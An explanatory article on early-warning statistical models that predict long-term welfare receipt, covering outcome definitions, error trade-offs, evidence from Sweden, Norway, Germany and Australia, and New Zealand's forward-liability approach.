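# Predicting long-term benefit dependence: how early-warning models for welfare recipients work, and the case for and against them

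## What does an early-warning system for benefit recipients do?

An early-warning system for benefit recipients uses records that a welfare agency already holds to estimate who will still be on benefits months or years from now, so that the agency can offer them help early. It does this with an early-warning model, a statistical formula that analysts fit to the histories of past recipients and then apply to new ones. Most of these models cover people who have just lost a job. American states have run them since the 1990s, and several public employment services in Europe (the offices that register jobseekers and help them find work) have built their own. Researchers usually call the practice statistical profiling.

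The agency hopes to prevent long-term benefit receipt, where the state pays someone a benefit for most or all of a period of years. The term doesn't specify why the person stays on the benefit. Politicians and many economists instead say "benefit dependence" or "welfare dependency", contested terms that treat a long stay as a problem and, according to critics, hint that the recipient is at fault.

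### Benefits, caseworkers and obligations

Governments support people who lack work or income through two broad kinds of benefit. Unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost wage of someone who recently held a job. It lasts for a fixed period, about half a year in many American states, and someone still drawing payments when it ends has "exhausted" the benefit. A means-tested benefit goes to people whose income and savings fall below a limit, whatever their work record, and can continue for as long as they stay below it. A partner's earnings normally count towards the limit. The main British example is Universal Credit, which merges six older means-tested benefits for people of working age (Institute for Government, *From disaster to completion*, 2026). People in low-paid work can also receive it, so someone who has received it for a long time may not have been out of work for that long.

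Recipients expected to look for work usually deal with the agency through a caseworker, called a "work coach" in British jobcentres. The caseworker's job is activation, which means providing services and enforcing obligations meant to move recipients into work. The services include counselling and training, and the obligations include attending meetings and applying for jobs. A recipient who fails to meet an obligation can face a sanction, which cuts or stops the benefit.

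Caseworkers' time is scarce, so a benefits agency has to decide whom its staff will see first and for how long. An early-warning model is one way to decide. At a hearing of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2025), the chair recalled the committee's finding that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, seemed complacent about how a shortage of work coaches was affecting claimants. The department had since made its cuts in jobcentre support permanent.

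### Entrants and people on the books

Most people who start a benefit leave it fairly soon, even though most of the people receiving it at any given moment are in the middle of a long stay.

Suppose ten people start a benefit every month. Nine stay for 2 months and one stays for 60. After five years the numbers settle, and on any day the agency has 9 × 2 = 18 short-stayers and 1 × 60 = 60 long-stayers on its books. Long-stayers are 10% of entrants but 77% of the 78 current recipients. If everybody receives the same monthly amount, they also account for 77% of the spending. Their share of recipients is higher than their share of entrants only because each of them is counted in 60 months rather than two.

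Three in four of an agency's current recipients are long-stayers, but only one in ten of this month's new claimants will become one. An agency that wants to act early therefore has a harder search than its caseload figures suggest.

The agency could also wait instead of using a model. In the example, every short-stayer has left after two months, so anyone still receiving benefits is a long-stayer. Real stays vary more, with some people leaving after five months and others after fifteen, so an agency that waits long enough to be sure loses much of the time in which it meant to help. Waiting is still a fair baseline for any model, because a forecast made on the first day is useful only if it works better than waiting a few months.

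### One claimant, step by step

Denise, an invented claimant, is 44 and has lost her job in a hotel laundry. She applies for a means-tested benefit, and the agency opens a file.

The agency already has Denise's age and address on file, along with who lives with her, what she earned in recent years and when she last claimed. The economists Dario Sansone and Anna Zhu started their study of Australian benefit records with 1,800 characteristics per person, according to their post on the policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among the useful ones were how much a person's yearly income varied and how often the person had moved house, which Denise has done three times in four years.

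Before an agency can score a claimant, its analysts need records of earlier claimants whose later histories they know, and an outcome definition, which is the exact quantity the model will predict. Sansone and Zhu chose the share of the next four years that a person spends on income support, according to IZA's summary of the study, *Machine learning in the welfare system* (2021). American states, where unemployment insurance ends after a fixed time, have mostly predicted whether a claimant will exhaust it. The Flemish employment service in northern Belgium predicts whether a jobseeker will be in work after six months. A seasonal worker who finds a job every spring and claims again every autumn could therefore look safe under the Flemish definition and risky under Sansone and Zhu's.

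Denise's agency uses a model to estimate how likely a claimant is to spend most of the next four years on benefits. Her estimate, called a risk score, is 62%. This means, roughly, that 62 in 100 earlier claimants with similar records spent most of the following four years on benefits. The score doesn't explain why they did, and it doesn't account for anything missing from Denise's file, such as her sister being about to open a café and wanting her to run the kitchen.

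The agency then compares Denise's score with a threshold, above which it acts. Her agency has set the threshold at 50%, so she gets a flag, a mark on her file. The statistics don't determine that number. Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021), in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, point out that an agency could equally choose 60% or 80%, or base the threshold on its budget. The American state of Kentucky used its budget. Its model sorted new claimants into twenty equal groups by predicted risk, and the state called the highest-risk group into a mandatory training programme, then the next group, and so on until the money ran out. Under a rule like Kentucky's, whether Denise gets a flag would depend partly on who else lost a job that month.

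The agency decides separately what to do when the system flags someone. Van Landeghem and colleagues distinguish profiling, which sorts people by risk, from targeting, which uses the result to decide what happens to them. An agency may use the results only to study which groups have trouble finding work, send everyone above the threshold to a programme automatically, or show the score to a caseworker and let her decide. Sansone and Zhu favour using scores to support caseworkers. They suggest online resources or occasional check-ins for people with low scores, training or counselling for those in the middle, and intensive case management, mental health services or housing assistance for those at the top.

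So with the same 62% score, Denise could be offered a course, or ordered to attend one and sanctioned if she stays away. Or her caseworker could talk to her, hear about the café and close the matter. When Van Landeghem and colleagues wrote, they knew of no good evidence on whether caseworkers direct help better when given such scores.

### Two ways of being wrong

If Denise would have left benefits soon without help, the flag was a false positive. A false negative occurs when the system doesn't flag someone who then stays on benefits for years.

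Suppose the agency scores 1,000 new claimants, of whom 100 will become long-term recipients, the same one in ten as before. It flags 150 people, and 60 of those turn out to be long-term recipients. Recall is the share of eventual long-term recipients whom the agency flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged people who do become long-term recipients, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. There are 90 false positives and 40 false negatives. (Terms vary between authors. "Sensitivity" usually means recall, but Van Landeghem and colleagues use it for what is here called precision.)

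Reports on these models often give a single figure for accuracy, the share of all people whom the model sorted correctly. When the outcome is rare, this figure mostly reflects how rare it is. In the example, the model sorted 60 flagged long-stayers and 810 unflagged short-stayers correctly, so its accuracy is 87%. An agency that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 people are short-stayers.

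Accuracy is more informative when the two outcomes are closer to equally common. The Flemish service labels jobseekers high-risk if the model gives them less than a 45% chance of being in work after six months, which covers about a third of new jobseekers. Van Landeghem and colleagues report that this rule is 66% accurate, compared with 50.2% for choosing the same number of people at random and 58% for choosing people with little education. They call the gain over random selection modest.

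With a lower threshold, the agency misses fewer people who need help but flags more who do not. Van Landeghem and colleagues imagine a government that sets a low threshold because it worries about people in need going without support. After an election, a new government raises it to save money. Neither government has made a technical error. The right threshold also depends on what happens to the people flagged. A needless offer of voluntary training does Denise very little harm, but a needless compulsory programme may take weeks away from her job search.

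### Models that look for fraud and error

Welfare agencies also score claimants to find fraud and mistakes, sometimes using the same records and similar methods. A fraud or error model estimates whether a claim is wrong today. An official can check that estimate against a payslip or a tenancy agreement, so the agency soon learns whether it was right. An early-warning model makes a prediction about future years, which no document can confirm, and the person it flags may have done nothing improper. Helping claimants makes the predictions even harder to check. If a training course gets a flagged claimant a job, the data will show that she left benefits, just as it would for someone the agency had flagged by mistake.

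The DWP regularly uses a model to detect fraud in requests for advances, the early payments that new Universal Credit claimants can request while they wait for their first regular one. According to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model scores each request and refers those with a high fraud risk to an employee, who approves or declines the payment. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know whether the case came from the model or from a randomly chosen control group. The department found the model about three times as effective at finding risky requests as random selection. It also measured one harm from false positives, finding that legitimate claimants referred by the model typically waited one day longer for their money. An agency cannot produce comparable figures for an early-warning model as quickly, because it must wait years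 to learn who would have stayed on benefits.

The DWP's statements about wider use of machine learning in the Targeted Case Review need careful reading. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes the review as a check that someone is getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. It may uncover an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases for these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). On 22 October 2026, when asked about benefit claims referred for investigation by AI, the DWP replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Four weeks later it was testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for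 review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

The October and November statements are compatible if a review does not count as a fraud investigation and a referral that passes through a member of staff does not count as direct. Those distinctions may not be obvious to a claimant who receives a letter. Either way, the model concerns whether a current claim is correct, not how long the claimant will continue to need the benefit.

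### Where such systems exist

One of the newest plans would give the warning before any long-term benefit begins. Belgium's health insurance funds handle the payments and paperwork for workers on extended sick leave. About 576,000 Belgians were off sick for more than a year in 2025, according to BRF's *Jährliche Kontrolluntersuchung für Langzeitkranke wird Pflicht*, and rules that took effect on 1 December 2026 make an annual check-up compulsory for the long-term sick. The Christian fund, CM, wants to reach people sooner by searching health data, from 2027, for employees who are still at work but heading for a long illness, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian health fund wants to deploy AI* (2026). It would look for signs such as frequent short absences, repeated physiotherapy and continuing medication.

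CM says the software will only detect, and that doctors, health consultants and return-to-work coordinators will handle everything afterwards. A pilot with the Antwerp Management School is already following employees under mounting pressure at 12 companies. The companies change their working methods for several weeks to see what keeps people from dropping out, so the pilot tests ways to prevent dropout more than it tests predictions of who will drop out. CM's chairman, Luc Van Gorp, accepts that the plan may need changes in the law. The plan would also use medical information far more intimate than the earnings and claims in a file like Denise's.

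Elsewhere, governments have both started such systems and dropped them.

| Place | What the model estimates, and why | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether a new claimant will exhaust unemployment insurance, to select people for re-employment services | Federal law has required states to profile claimants since 1993 |
| Flanders | Whether a jobseeker will be in work after six months, to identify those at high risk | Operating when Van Landeghem and colleagues wrote in 2021 |
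| New Zealand | Which school leavers are likely to spend long periods on benefits, to offer them the Youth Service | Began in 2012 |
| Austria | A jobseeker's chances of finding work, to divide up support | The data protection authority halted it in 2020, before the planned national launch; litigation followed |
| Poland | Which of three profiles an unemployed person fits, to determine the help available | Began in 2014; abolished in 2019 |
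| Australia | Share of the next four years spent on income support, to guide early help | Research by Sansone and Zhu, not an operating system |
| Belgium (CM) | Which employees are heading for long-term sick leave, to prevent it | Planned for 2027, according to The Brussels Times |

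## Why try to spot long-term benefit receipt early?

The argument for an early-warning system depends on five claims. The first is that long stays on benefits harm recipients or cost the public a great deal. The second is that an agency can predict who is heading for one. The third is that help works better, or costs less, if it comes early. The fourth is that there isn't enough help for everyone, and the fifth is that using a risk score would get help to the right people more often than caseworkers and rules do now. Someone can accept most of these claims and still reject the system. For instance, if there were enough help for everyone, an agency wouldn't need a score to ration it.

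### Harm to people and cost to budgets

In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Early Warning System for Welfare Recipients*, a 2023 article on their Australian study, Sansone and Zhu give several reasons for wanting to reduce long-term benefit receipt. People who receive income support for years are the most likely to suffer lasting disadvantage and social exclusion, and their payments strain government budgets. Sansone and Zhu add that entrenched reliance on benefits reduces economic output and leads parents to pass "welfare cultures" on to their children.

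Australia's strict means test ties benefit receipt closely to hardship. In 2018, when the median personal income was 48,400 Australian dollars a year, the maximum income support payment ranged from 12,400 for unemployed people to 20,700 for disabled people. So long-term recipients are poor, but benefits didn't necessarily make them poor. A man whose disability keeps him from working may be poor while he receives benefits, but he would be poorer without them.

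Sansone and Zhu accept part of this in a footnote, writing that receiving benefits is "not necessarily a problem in and of itself" because benefits can protect people's health and well-being, particularly after an unexpected shock or where there are major structural barriers to work. They see entrenched reliance differently, as an unintended consequence of benefit rules that weaken the incentive to work. But their outcome measure counts days on any income support, including disability and carer payments, so it doesn't distinguish four years of protection from four years of entrenched reliance.

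The cost to budgets is easier to establish. Australia spent 112.4 billion dollars on social security in 2017–18, and almost three in four working-age recipients of income support in 2018 had been on a payment for at least two years. The value of a saving depends on how the agency makes it. A recipient who moves into a steady job gains along with the treasury, but the treasury saves just as much if she loses her payment without finding a job, which leaves her worse off.

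The two versions of the study put different goals first. In the abstract of the working paper, Sansone and Zhu (2021) wrote that better detection could bring governments "large savings in accrued welfare costs". In the abstract of the 2023 article, they wrote instead that it could let governments offer timely support. They acknowledged in the working paper that their study served both policies that meet need and policies that reduce government transfers. An agency could use the same list of flagged people for either purpose.

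### Can an agency see a long stay coming?

*The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) is a detailed test from Sweden. It covers every unemployment spell that people aged 25 to 54 began there between 1992 and 2016, more than seven million in total. The study links the employment service's register to tax and employer records. The linked data include each person's past income, earlier spells of unemployment, days on unemployment and disability benefits, and time in their last job. For some people, they also include savings, debts and, for men tested for military service, IQ scores.

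Their main analysis covers unemployment spells that began in 2006. They fitted a model to some of these spells to predict whether a person would leave unemployment within six months, then tested it on 122,590 others. On average, 70% of people left in that time. The predicted chances ranged from below 53% for the fifth of people with the worst prospects to above 86% for the fifth with the best.

Mueller and Spinnewijn compared kinds of information by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. With only basic facts such as age, sex, education and family, R² was 0.057. Adding employment history raised it to 0.129, and adding everything else in the main model raised it only to 0.136. Most of the gain from employment history came from the year before the person lost work. Adding details of wealth to the full model improved it very little, and adding IQ scores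 didn't improve it. A linear formula did as well as the machine-learning methods, so good records mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

An R² of 0.136 is better than it sounds, because the outcome is either yes or no, and someone with a 70% chance of leaving either leaves or stays. Mueller and Spinnewijn point out that if people's true chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an agency that knew each one exactly would still reach an R² of only a third.

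The model also identifies high-risk jobseekers sooner than waiting to see who stays unemployed. In the Swedish data, 30% of new jobseekers were still unemployed after six months, compared with 67% of the tenth with the worst predicted prospects. Without a model, an agency would have to wait about three and a half months before the jobseekers still registered faced an average risk that high. The advantage shrinks in recessions, when employment services have the most new claimants to sort, because people with good records also struggle to find work and the high-risk group stands out less.

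Six months of unemployment is much shorter than the years on benefits that worry governments. Sansone and Zhu predicted four years ahead, with an R² at least 14 percentage points higher than that of simpler methods, but their predictions covered everyone registered with the agency, including people who had already been on benefits for a long time. It is harder to predict a long stay on the day someone first claims.

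### Does time out of work do the damage?

The Swedish figures seem to strongly support acting early. New jobseekers had a 70% chance of leaving unemployment in the next six months. The chance was 55% for people who had already been out of work for six months, and 49% for those who had been out of work for a year.

State dependence could explain this, meaning that time out of work itself makes it harder to leave benefits because skills fade and employers grow suspicious. But selection could produce the same figures, because people who find jobs easily leave first and those who remain had poorer chances from the start.

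Suppose 100 people lose their jobs. Fifty of them have a 90% chance of finding work in any six months, and the other fifty have a 50% chance, however long they have been looking. The average is 70%. After six months, 5 people from the first group and 25 from the second are still unemployed, and the average chance among these 30 is 57%. The average has fallen by 13 points although nobody's own chance has changed. The agency's statistics would look the same if all 100 people had started with a 70% chance and six months out of work had cut it to 57%.

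The agency should act differently in the two cases. If everyone starts out the same, there is nothing for a risk score to predict, and the agency should help as many people as it can before their chances fall. If there is a quick group and a slow group, the slow group is as employable in month seven as in month one, but delaying a training course until then costs them months of wages. To avoid that delay, the agency has to identify them on the first day. Suppose it has 50 places on a course. If it gives them all to the slow group, it reaches 25 of the 30 people who would otherwise still be unemployed after six months, along with 25 who would have left anyway. If it hands out the places at random, it reaches about 15 of the 30.

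The less harm time out of work does in itself, the less reason there is to act quickly and the more reason there is to identify, at the start, people likely to stay on benefits long term.

To find out which explanation fits Sweden better, Mueller and Spinnewijn fitted a second model to people who had already been unemployed for six months and applied it to people who had just lost their jobs. If the characteristics that went with poor chances at six months also went with poor results at the start, the difference between people was there all along. They calculated the part of the fall due to selection as

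covariance of (actual job-finding at the start, predicted chance at six months) ÷ (1 − average chance at the start).

The covariance measures how closely the two move together. In the example above, nobody's chance changes, so the covariance is just the variance of the chances, 0.04. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.13, which is the whole fall from 70% to 57%. In the Swedish data the covariance was about 0.022, so selection accounts for about 7.5 percentage points, or 49%, of the fall from 70% to 55%.

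That figure is a minimum, because the registers don't record everything that affects a person's chances. Mueller and Spinnewijn estimated the missing part from people who had been unemployed more than once. Those who were slow to find work in one spell tended to be slow in another, and the records accounted for only 58% of this lasting difference. If the records capture the same share of all the differences between people, selection explains 84% of the fall. That assumption is hard to check, so the true share could be anywhere between the two figures. Even at the lower figure, time out of work explains only about half of the fall.

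The decline also differed between people. Over a year, the predicted chance of finding work fell by about 30 percentage points for the fifth with the best starting chances, but not at all for the fifth with the worst. Mueller and Spinnewijn can't rule out that unrecorded differences between people cause some of this gap. If the pattern is real, delay does the least harm to the job prospects of the people whom an early-warning model flags.

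Evidence is mixed on how much being out of work itself hurts job prospects. Mueller and Spinnewijn discuss an American experiment by Kroft and colleagues in which employers' callbacks to job applicants fell by about 40% over the first year of unemployment. Mueller and Spinnewijn's own results imply that time out of work reduces the chance of finding a job by at most 16% over a year. They cite research suggesting that fewer callbacks may not lead to many fewer people being hired.

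None of this measures the effects of helping people. Mueller and Spinnewijn note that helping high-risk people early is efficient only if they gain more from help than others do and if that gain doesn't grow the longer they stay unemployed. They don't test either condition; doing so would require trials of actual programmes.

### State dependence in welfare receipt

Time on a means-tested benefit may have a larger lasting effect. In *Time Aggregation and State Dependence in Welfare Receipt* (2016, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2017), Bhuller, Brinch and Königs followed young Norwegians month by month from the age of 18. They studied social assistance, which guarantees a minimum income to people who can't otherwise cover their living costs, and asked how much receiving it once raises the chance of receiving it again, after allowing for lasting differences between people.

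The effect was large from one month to the next, but most of it faded within a year. Someone who had just started on the benefit for the first time had a 37.3% chance of receiving it the following month, compared with 0.3% for someone who had never received it. Someone who had been on the benefit twelve months earlier had a 6.3% chance of being on it now, compared with 1.3% for someone who had not.

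Bhuller and colleagues also found that leaving became harder the longer a stay on benefits lasted, mostly in the first five months. A first stay permanently raised the monthly chance of a new claim from about 0.3% to 1.1%, while later stays added little. They suggest that the first claim teaches people how the system works or reduces the stigma they feel.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Benefit histories simulated with Bhuller and colleagues' best model showed less than half the year-to-year state dependence of real ones. Their simpler yearly models put the effect at 5 percentage points when they counted people on the benefit in December, and 16 when they counted people on it at any time in the year. A temporary problem can also look like state dependence in models of this kind. Someone who is ill for four months will probably claim in all four because they are ill, not because they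 claimed in the first.

The Norwegian results give some support to acting fast, since the first few months seem to matter most. But if the first claim causes the lasting harm, a warning after someone has claimed comes too late to prevent it.

They don't contradict the Swedish results either. Bhuller and colleagues studied younger people on a different benefit, and they measured who received it rather than who found work. A woman who has learned how to claim may do so sooner the next time she loses a job, even if employers are just as willing to hire her. Her record will show more time on benefits, but she may just be getting money she previously went without.

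### When help is scarce

Sansone and Zhu report that Australian caseworkers have more than 100 clients each on average. Working out which clients are at high risk of long-term benefit receipt takes time that caseworkers could spend helping them. A model could do the first sorting, and Sansone and Zhu say that caseworkers could use the results without extra training.

The shortage of caseworkers is partly a budget choice, and a government could hire more of them instead of buying a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compared these options using the records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Its model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

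If 150 of 1,000 new jobseekers will be out of work for more than a year, an agency that sees the 100 people with the highest predicted risk will find about 42 of the 150, based on the German results. It will find about 84 if it sees the 250 people with the highest predicted risk, and it would have to see about 400 to find at least three quarters.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then compared seeing an extra tenth of all jobseekers with improving the model's R² by 0.1. Over a wide range of starting points, the agency found more of the people at risk by seeing more jobseekers. Better prediction helped more when the agency started out choosing people at random and could already see at least a tenth of all jobseekers. A simple model made up of a chain of four yes-or-no questions found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model.

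This doesn't settle how an agency should spend its money, because seeing an extra 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers means paying more staff every year, while a better model might cost much less. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up covering German employment services and Ethiopian cash transfers, concluded that the best investment depends on each programme's data, budget and existing capacity. The 2025 study also assumed that flagging someone by mistake does no harm. That assumption fails where a flag leads to a compulsory programme, which weakens the case for seeing more people.

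### Scores against present practice

Whether an individual risk score helps depends on how agencies currently choose people for support. In 2016 Australia began Try, Test and Learn, a 92-million-dollar initiative that offered mentoring, short courses and work placements to young carers, young parents and students on benefits. The government chose these groups largely because actuaries had estimated that their lifetime welfare costs would be high. Every student on benefits belonged to a target group, regardless of her own prospects. With individual scores, agencies could identify the students who were likely to need help.

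In Sweden, caseworkers had a large say in who got training or job-search help. Mueller and Spinnewijn found that people who started such programmes in their first six months had an average predicted risk of long-term unemployment of 39%, not far above the 30% for all jobseekers. If the service had offered the same number of places to the people with the highest scores, the average would have been 67%. The caseworkers were clearly not choosing by risk alone. They may have chosen badly, or picked people they thought would benefit from a course, which a risk score doesn't measure.

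The Australian government contracts out all its employment services for unemployed people to private and non-profit providers and ties part of their pay to results. Sansone and Zhu distrust current practice there partly because researchers they cite found that the providers' caseworkers engaged in cream-skimming, giving services to the people who were easiest to place in work.

Suppose a provider has one place on a course and receives a fee if the person who takes it finds a job. One client has an 80% chance of finding work without the course and 85% with it. Another has a 20% chance without it and 40% with it. The provider is more than twice as likely to earn the fee if it chooses the first client, but the public benefits more if it chooses the second, because the course raises her chances by 20 percentage points rather than 5.

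Sansone and Zhu propose using risk scores as a "governance and auditing tool" for this problem. The government could use its own estimate of each client's risk to pay providers more for placing high-risk clients and to check whether providers were neglecting them. Sansone and Zhu did not test the idea. A provider could still use information from interviews that isn't in the government's records to favour the easiest clients among those with similar scores. And if providers can see the scores but fees are the same for every client, they can use the scores to identify which clients to avoid.

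## What counts as long-term benefit dependence?

Sansone and Zhu suggest paying providers according to their clients' risk, which first requires defining what the clients are at risk of. Agencies and researchers have used at least six outcome definitions. Some measure time on benefits, while others measure time without work, where a family's income comes from, or how much a person will cost the state in future.

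Four invented people help to compare them. Graham, 52, injured his spine ten years ago and lives alone on a means-tested disability pension of $15,000 a year. Priya, 34, is raising two children alone. She earns $25,000 a year in a pharmacy and has received a means-tested top-up of $7,000 a year since her younger child was born five years ago. Tomasz, 41, is a roofer who earns $32,000 between spring and autumn and claims $4,800 in unemployment benefit over four months every winter. Ellie, 19, lives alone and is three months into her first claim, which pays $1,000 a month. Before that she earned $600 a month in a shop.

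### Time on benefits

Sansone and Zhu calculated the share of days between 1 January 2015 and 31 December 2018 on which a person received any income support payment. They considered four years long enough to identify long-term receipt and short enough not to hide how people's needs change over a lifetime. Over the past four years, Graham and Priya each received payments on 100% of days, Tomasz on 33% and Ellie on 6%.

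The size of the payment makes no difference. A day on which Priya gets $19 counts as much as a day on which Graham gets $41. Priya counts because Australian income support includes parenting payments, which shrink gradually as earnings rise. It also includes student payments, so someone who receives one throughout a four-year degree has the same 100% as Graham.

Sansone and Zhu preferred a share to a yes-or-no outcome because officials can choose the cut-off later. If a programme doesn't work for people who are always on benefits, caseworkers could offer it instead to those with a predicted share between 50% and 75%. In the study's sample, 36.7% of people received income support throughout the four years. Another 32.3% never did, because the sample included people who received only other payments, such as family benefits. The cut-off therefore matters only for the remaining 31%.

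A stricter definition counts only people who were on support the whole time. It is simple, but a two-week gap would exclude Graham. A looser one counts anyone who was on support at two separate dates. Sansone and Zhu cite official figures showing that 56% of Australians on income support in 2009 were receiving it in 2018, but that group could include people who had worked for most of the years between.

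In Britain, a study published in October 2026 counted years. It was the work of McKnight and Kayitale, in *Breaking Free*, for the Social Mobility Commission, an independent body that advises the government. Using a survey that returns to the same households every year, they found that 19% of working-age people had received means-tested benefits in three of the previous four years. In 2023–24, 21% were receiving such benefits, down from 32% in 2009–10, just after the financial crisis. Long-term receipt was far more common in some groups:

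| Group | Long-term recipients, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Single-parent families | 72% |
| People with no formal qualifications | 58% |
| Graduates | 11% |
| People with a long-standing limiting illness or disability | 42% |
| People without one | 12% |

For a woman in poor health with low qualifications in a deprived area, the predicted probability of long-term receipt was 92%.

In the study's foreword, the commission's chair, Alun Francis, says that roughly half of recipients are still on benefits the following year, but also that only about 10% now leave in a year. These figures can't describe the same people. If 10% left each year, 73 out of 100 recipients would still be on benefits after three years, compared with 12 or 13 if half left each year. The lower exit rate fits better with the finding that nearly as many people had received benefits in three of the past four years (19%) as were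 receiving them in 2023–24 (21%).

Francis also writes that time on benefits "actively erodes" people's chances of leaving. A falling exit rate isn't enough to show this, because people who find work easily leave first, as in Sweden.

Graham and Priya are both long-term recipients under the British definition, and Priya's situation is common. In *What's gone wrong with welfare?*, Gregg (2026) counts 8.4 million people in families receiving Universal Credit in May 2026, of whom 5.2 million were out of work. That leaves 3.2 million, or 38%, in work.

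Whether Tomasz counts depends on how we define a benefit year. If any payment during the year is enough, he has four benefit years out of four. If the survey asks only about current benefits, he has four if he is interviewed in winter and none if he is interviewed in summer. A similar choice tripled the estimated state dependence in Bhuller and colleagues' yearly models of Norwegian benefit receipt.

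### Time without work

Employment services usually measure how long someone has been unemployed, meaning without a job, available for work and looking for it. The Flemish and Swedish models used a six-month threshold for long-term unemployment, and Germany uses one year.

None of the four people is long-term unemployed under either limit. Graham isn't looking for work, Priya has a job, Tomasz goes back to roofing every spring and Ellie has been out of work for only three months. The count also restarts after each job. Someone who is unemployed for ten months, works for one and is then unemployed for another ten has been out of work for 20 of 21 months, but never for a year at a stretch.

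"Workless" is a broader term that includes people who aren't looking for a job. The Centre for Social Justice's *Children in long-term workless households hits nine-year high, analysis reveals* (2025) counts homes where no parent has worked for over a year, and reports that 1.2 million British children lived in such homes in 2024. If Graham had a child living with him, that child would be among them.

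The share of long-term cases can rise even when their number doesn't. Sansone and Zhu report that 24.5% of unemployed Australians in 2018 had been looking for work for more than a year, up from 14.8% in 2009. But a recession lowers the long-term share by adding many newly unemployed people, and a recovery raises it again as those people find jobs.

### Share of family income

Under a 1994 law, the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes *Welfare Indicators* reports to Congress. They count a family as dependent if more than half of its income in a year comes from three programmes: cash welfare for families with children, food stamps, and Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment for elderly and disabled people. The definition excludes welfare income connected with work activities, but analysts lacked the data to separate it out.

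Graham counts as dependent if his pension is like Supplemental Security Income. If he had worked long enough to qualify for disability insurance, he could have the same injury and income without counting as dependent, because disability insurance isn't on the list of benefits that count. Priya gets 22% of her income from benefits, so she isn't dependent. Neither is Ellie, who got 36% of her income from benefits over the past year, or Tomasz, whose share would be 13% even if unemployment benefit were on the list.

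A family can also stop counting as dependent when it becomes poorer. Suppose a mother earns $8,500 and receives $9,000 from the three programmes, so that benefits make up 51% of her income. If the government cuts her benefits by $1,000, the share falls to 48% and she no longer counts as dependent.

### Future cost

Forward liability is the total that the state expects to pay someone in benefits from now on. Simon Chapple's *Forward liability and welfare reform in New Zealand* (2013) defines the figure for a whole country as the current and future fiscal costs of welfare, "appropriately discounted". For one person, the formula is

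forward liability = the sum, over each future year t, of (chance of receiving benefits in year t × amount received in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. Discounting makes distant payments count for less, because the government could invest money it doesn't have to pay out yet. At a rate of 3%, a dollar due in ten years counts as 74 cents today.

Suppose Graham has a 95% chance of receiving his $15,000 in each of the 13 years until he turns 65. The expected payment is $14,250 a year. Discounted to today's value, next year's payment is worth $13,835 and the last one $9,704, and the 13 payments total about $152,000.

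Ellie has only three months of history, so an actuary would rely mainly on what happened to people who first claimed at about her age. If they spent an average of 40% of their years up to 65 on benefits, her expected payment is $4,800 a year for 46 years, and her forward liability is about $119,000. Priya's forward liability is $48,000 if she has an 80% chance of receiving her top-up in each of the next ten years. Tomasz's is $61,000 if he has a 75% chance of claiming each winter until he is 65.

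The table shows whom an agency would flag under each definition. The first five rows use past data, as analysts do when they prepare the records a model learns from. The last row uses the estimates above and an arbitrary cut-off of $100,000.

| Definition | Graham | Priya | Tomasz | Ellie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the past four years on income support | Flag | Flag | No | No |
| Income support for the whole four years | Flag | Flag | No | No |
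| Unemployed for more than 6 or 12 months | No | No | No | No |
| More than half of the year's family income from listed benefits | Flag | No | No | No |
| Means-tested benefits in three of the past four years | Flag | Flag | Depends on how a year counts | No |
| Forward liability above $100,000 | Flag | No | No | Flag |

Graham gets a flag under five of the six definitions, though a job-search course may do little for him. Ellie, who may have more to gain from early help, gets one only under forward liability. Her forward liability depends heavily on her age. If she were 55, with the same 40% chance of being on benefits each year, it would be about $41,000.

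### New Zealand's investment approach

New Zealand made forward liability a way of running its benefit system, although the idea was not entirely new there. According to James (2015), in *The "investment approach"*, two analysts at the Department of Social Welfare argued in 1997 for spending money early to avoid future benefit costs. In October 2010, the Ministry of Social Development's report *Future Liability*, by McLeod and Wang (2010), estimated how long people would spend on benefits and what they would cost.

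By then the government had appointed a Welfare Working Group to find ways to reduce long-term dependency. In February 2011 the group recommended a work-focused system with targets for reducing future liability. O'Brien (2011), a social policy academic, called its proposed directions "destructive and divisive" and argued that they would not deliver the better outcomes the group said it wanted.

The new approach followed the example of the Accident Compensation Corporation, a state body that covers everyone in New Zealand for injuries. Like a private insurer, it has actuaries estimate what it will have to pay on past accidents. The ministry and the Treasury asked Taylor Fry, an Australian actuarial firm, whether the same could be done for benefits. Greenfield (2011), writing for the firm in *Actuarial Advice of Feasibility*, said it could, and believed no welfare system in the world had done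 it before.

Greenfield had to decide when a liability begins. An accident insurer's liability starts with the accident, but benefits have no comparable starting event. He considered counting everyone from birth or from age 18, but most New Zealanders never receive a benefit, so he narrowed the choice to either current recipients or both current and past recipients. The liability would include someone like Tomasz all year if it covered past recipients, but only in winter if it didn't.

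Greenfield's valuation stopped at 65 because the state pension was outside his brief. It included the cost of case management and support programmes as well as the benefits themselves. He wanted a central estimate, as likely to be too high as too low. He advised putting off any calculation of the estimate's uncertainty, "perhaps indefinitely", because a government doesn't need to hold reserves as an insurer does.

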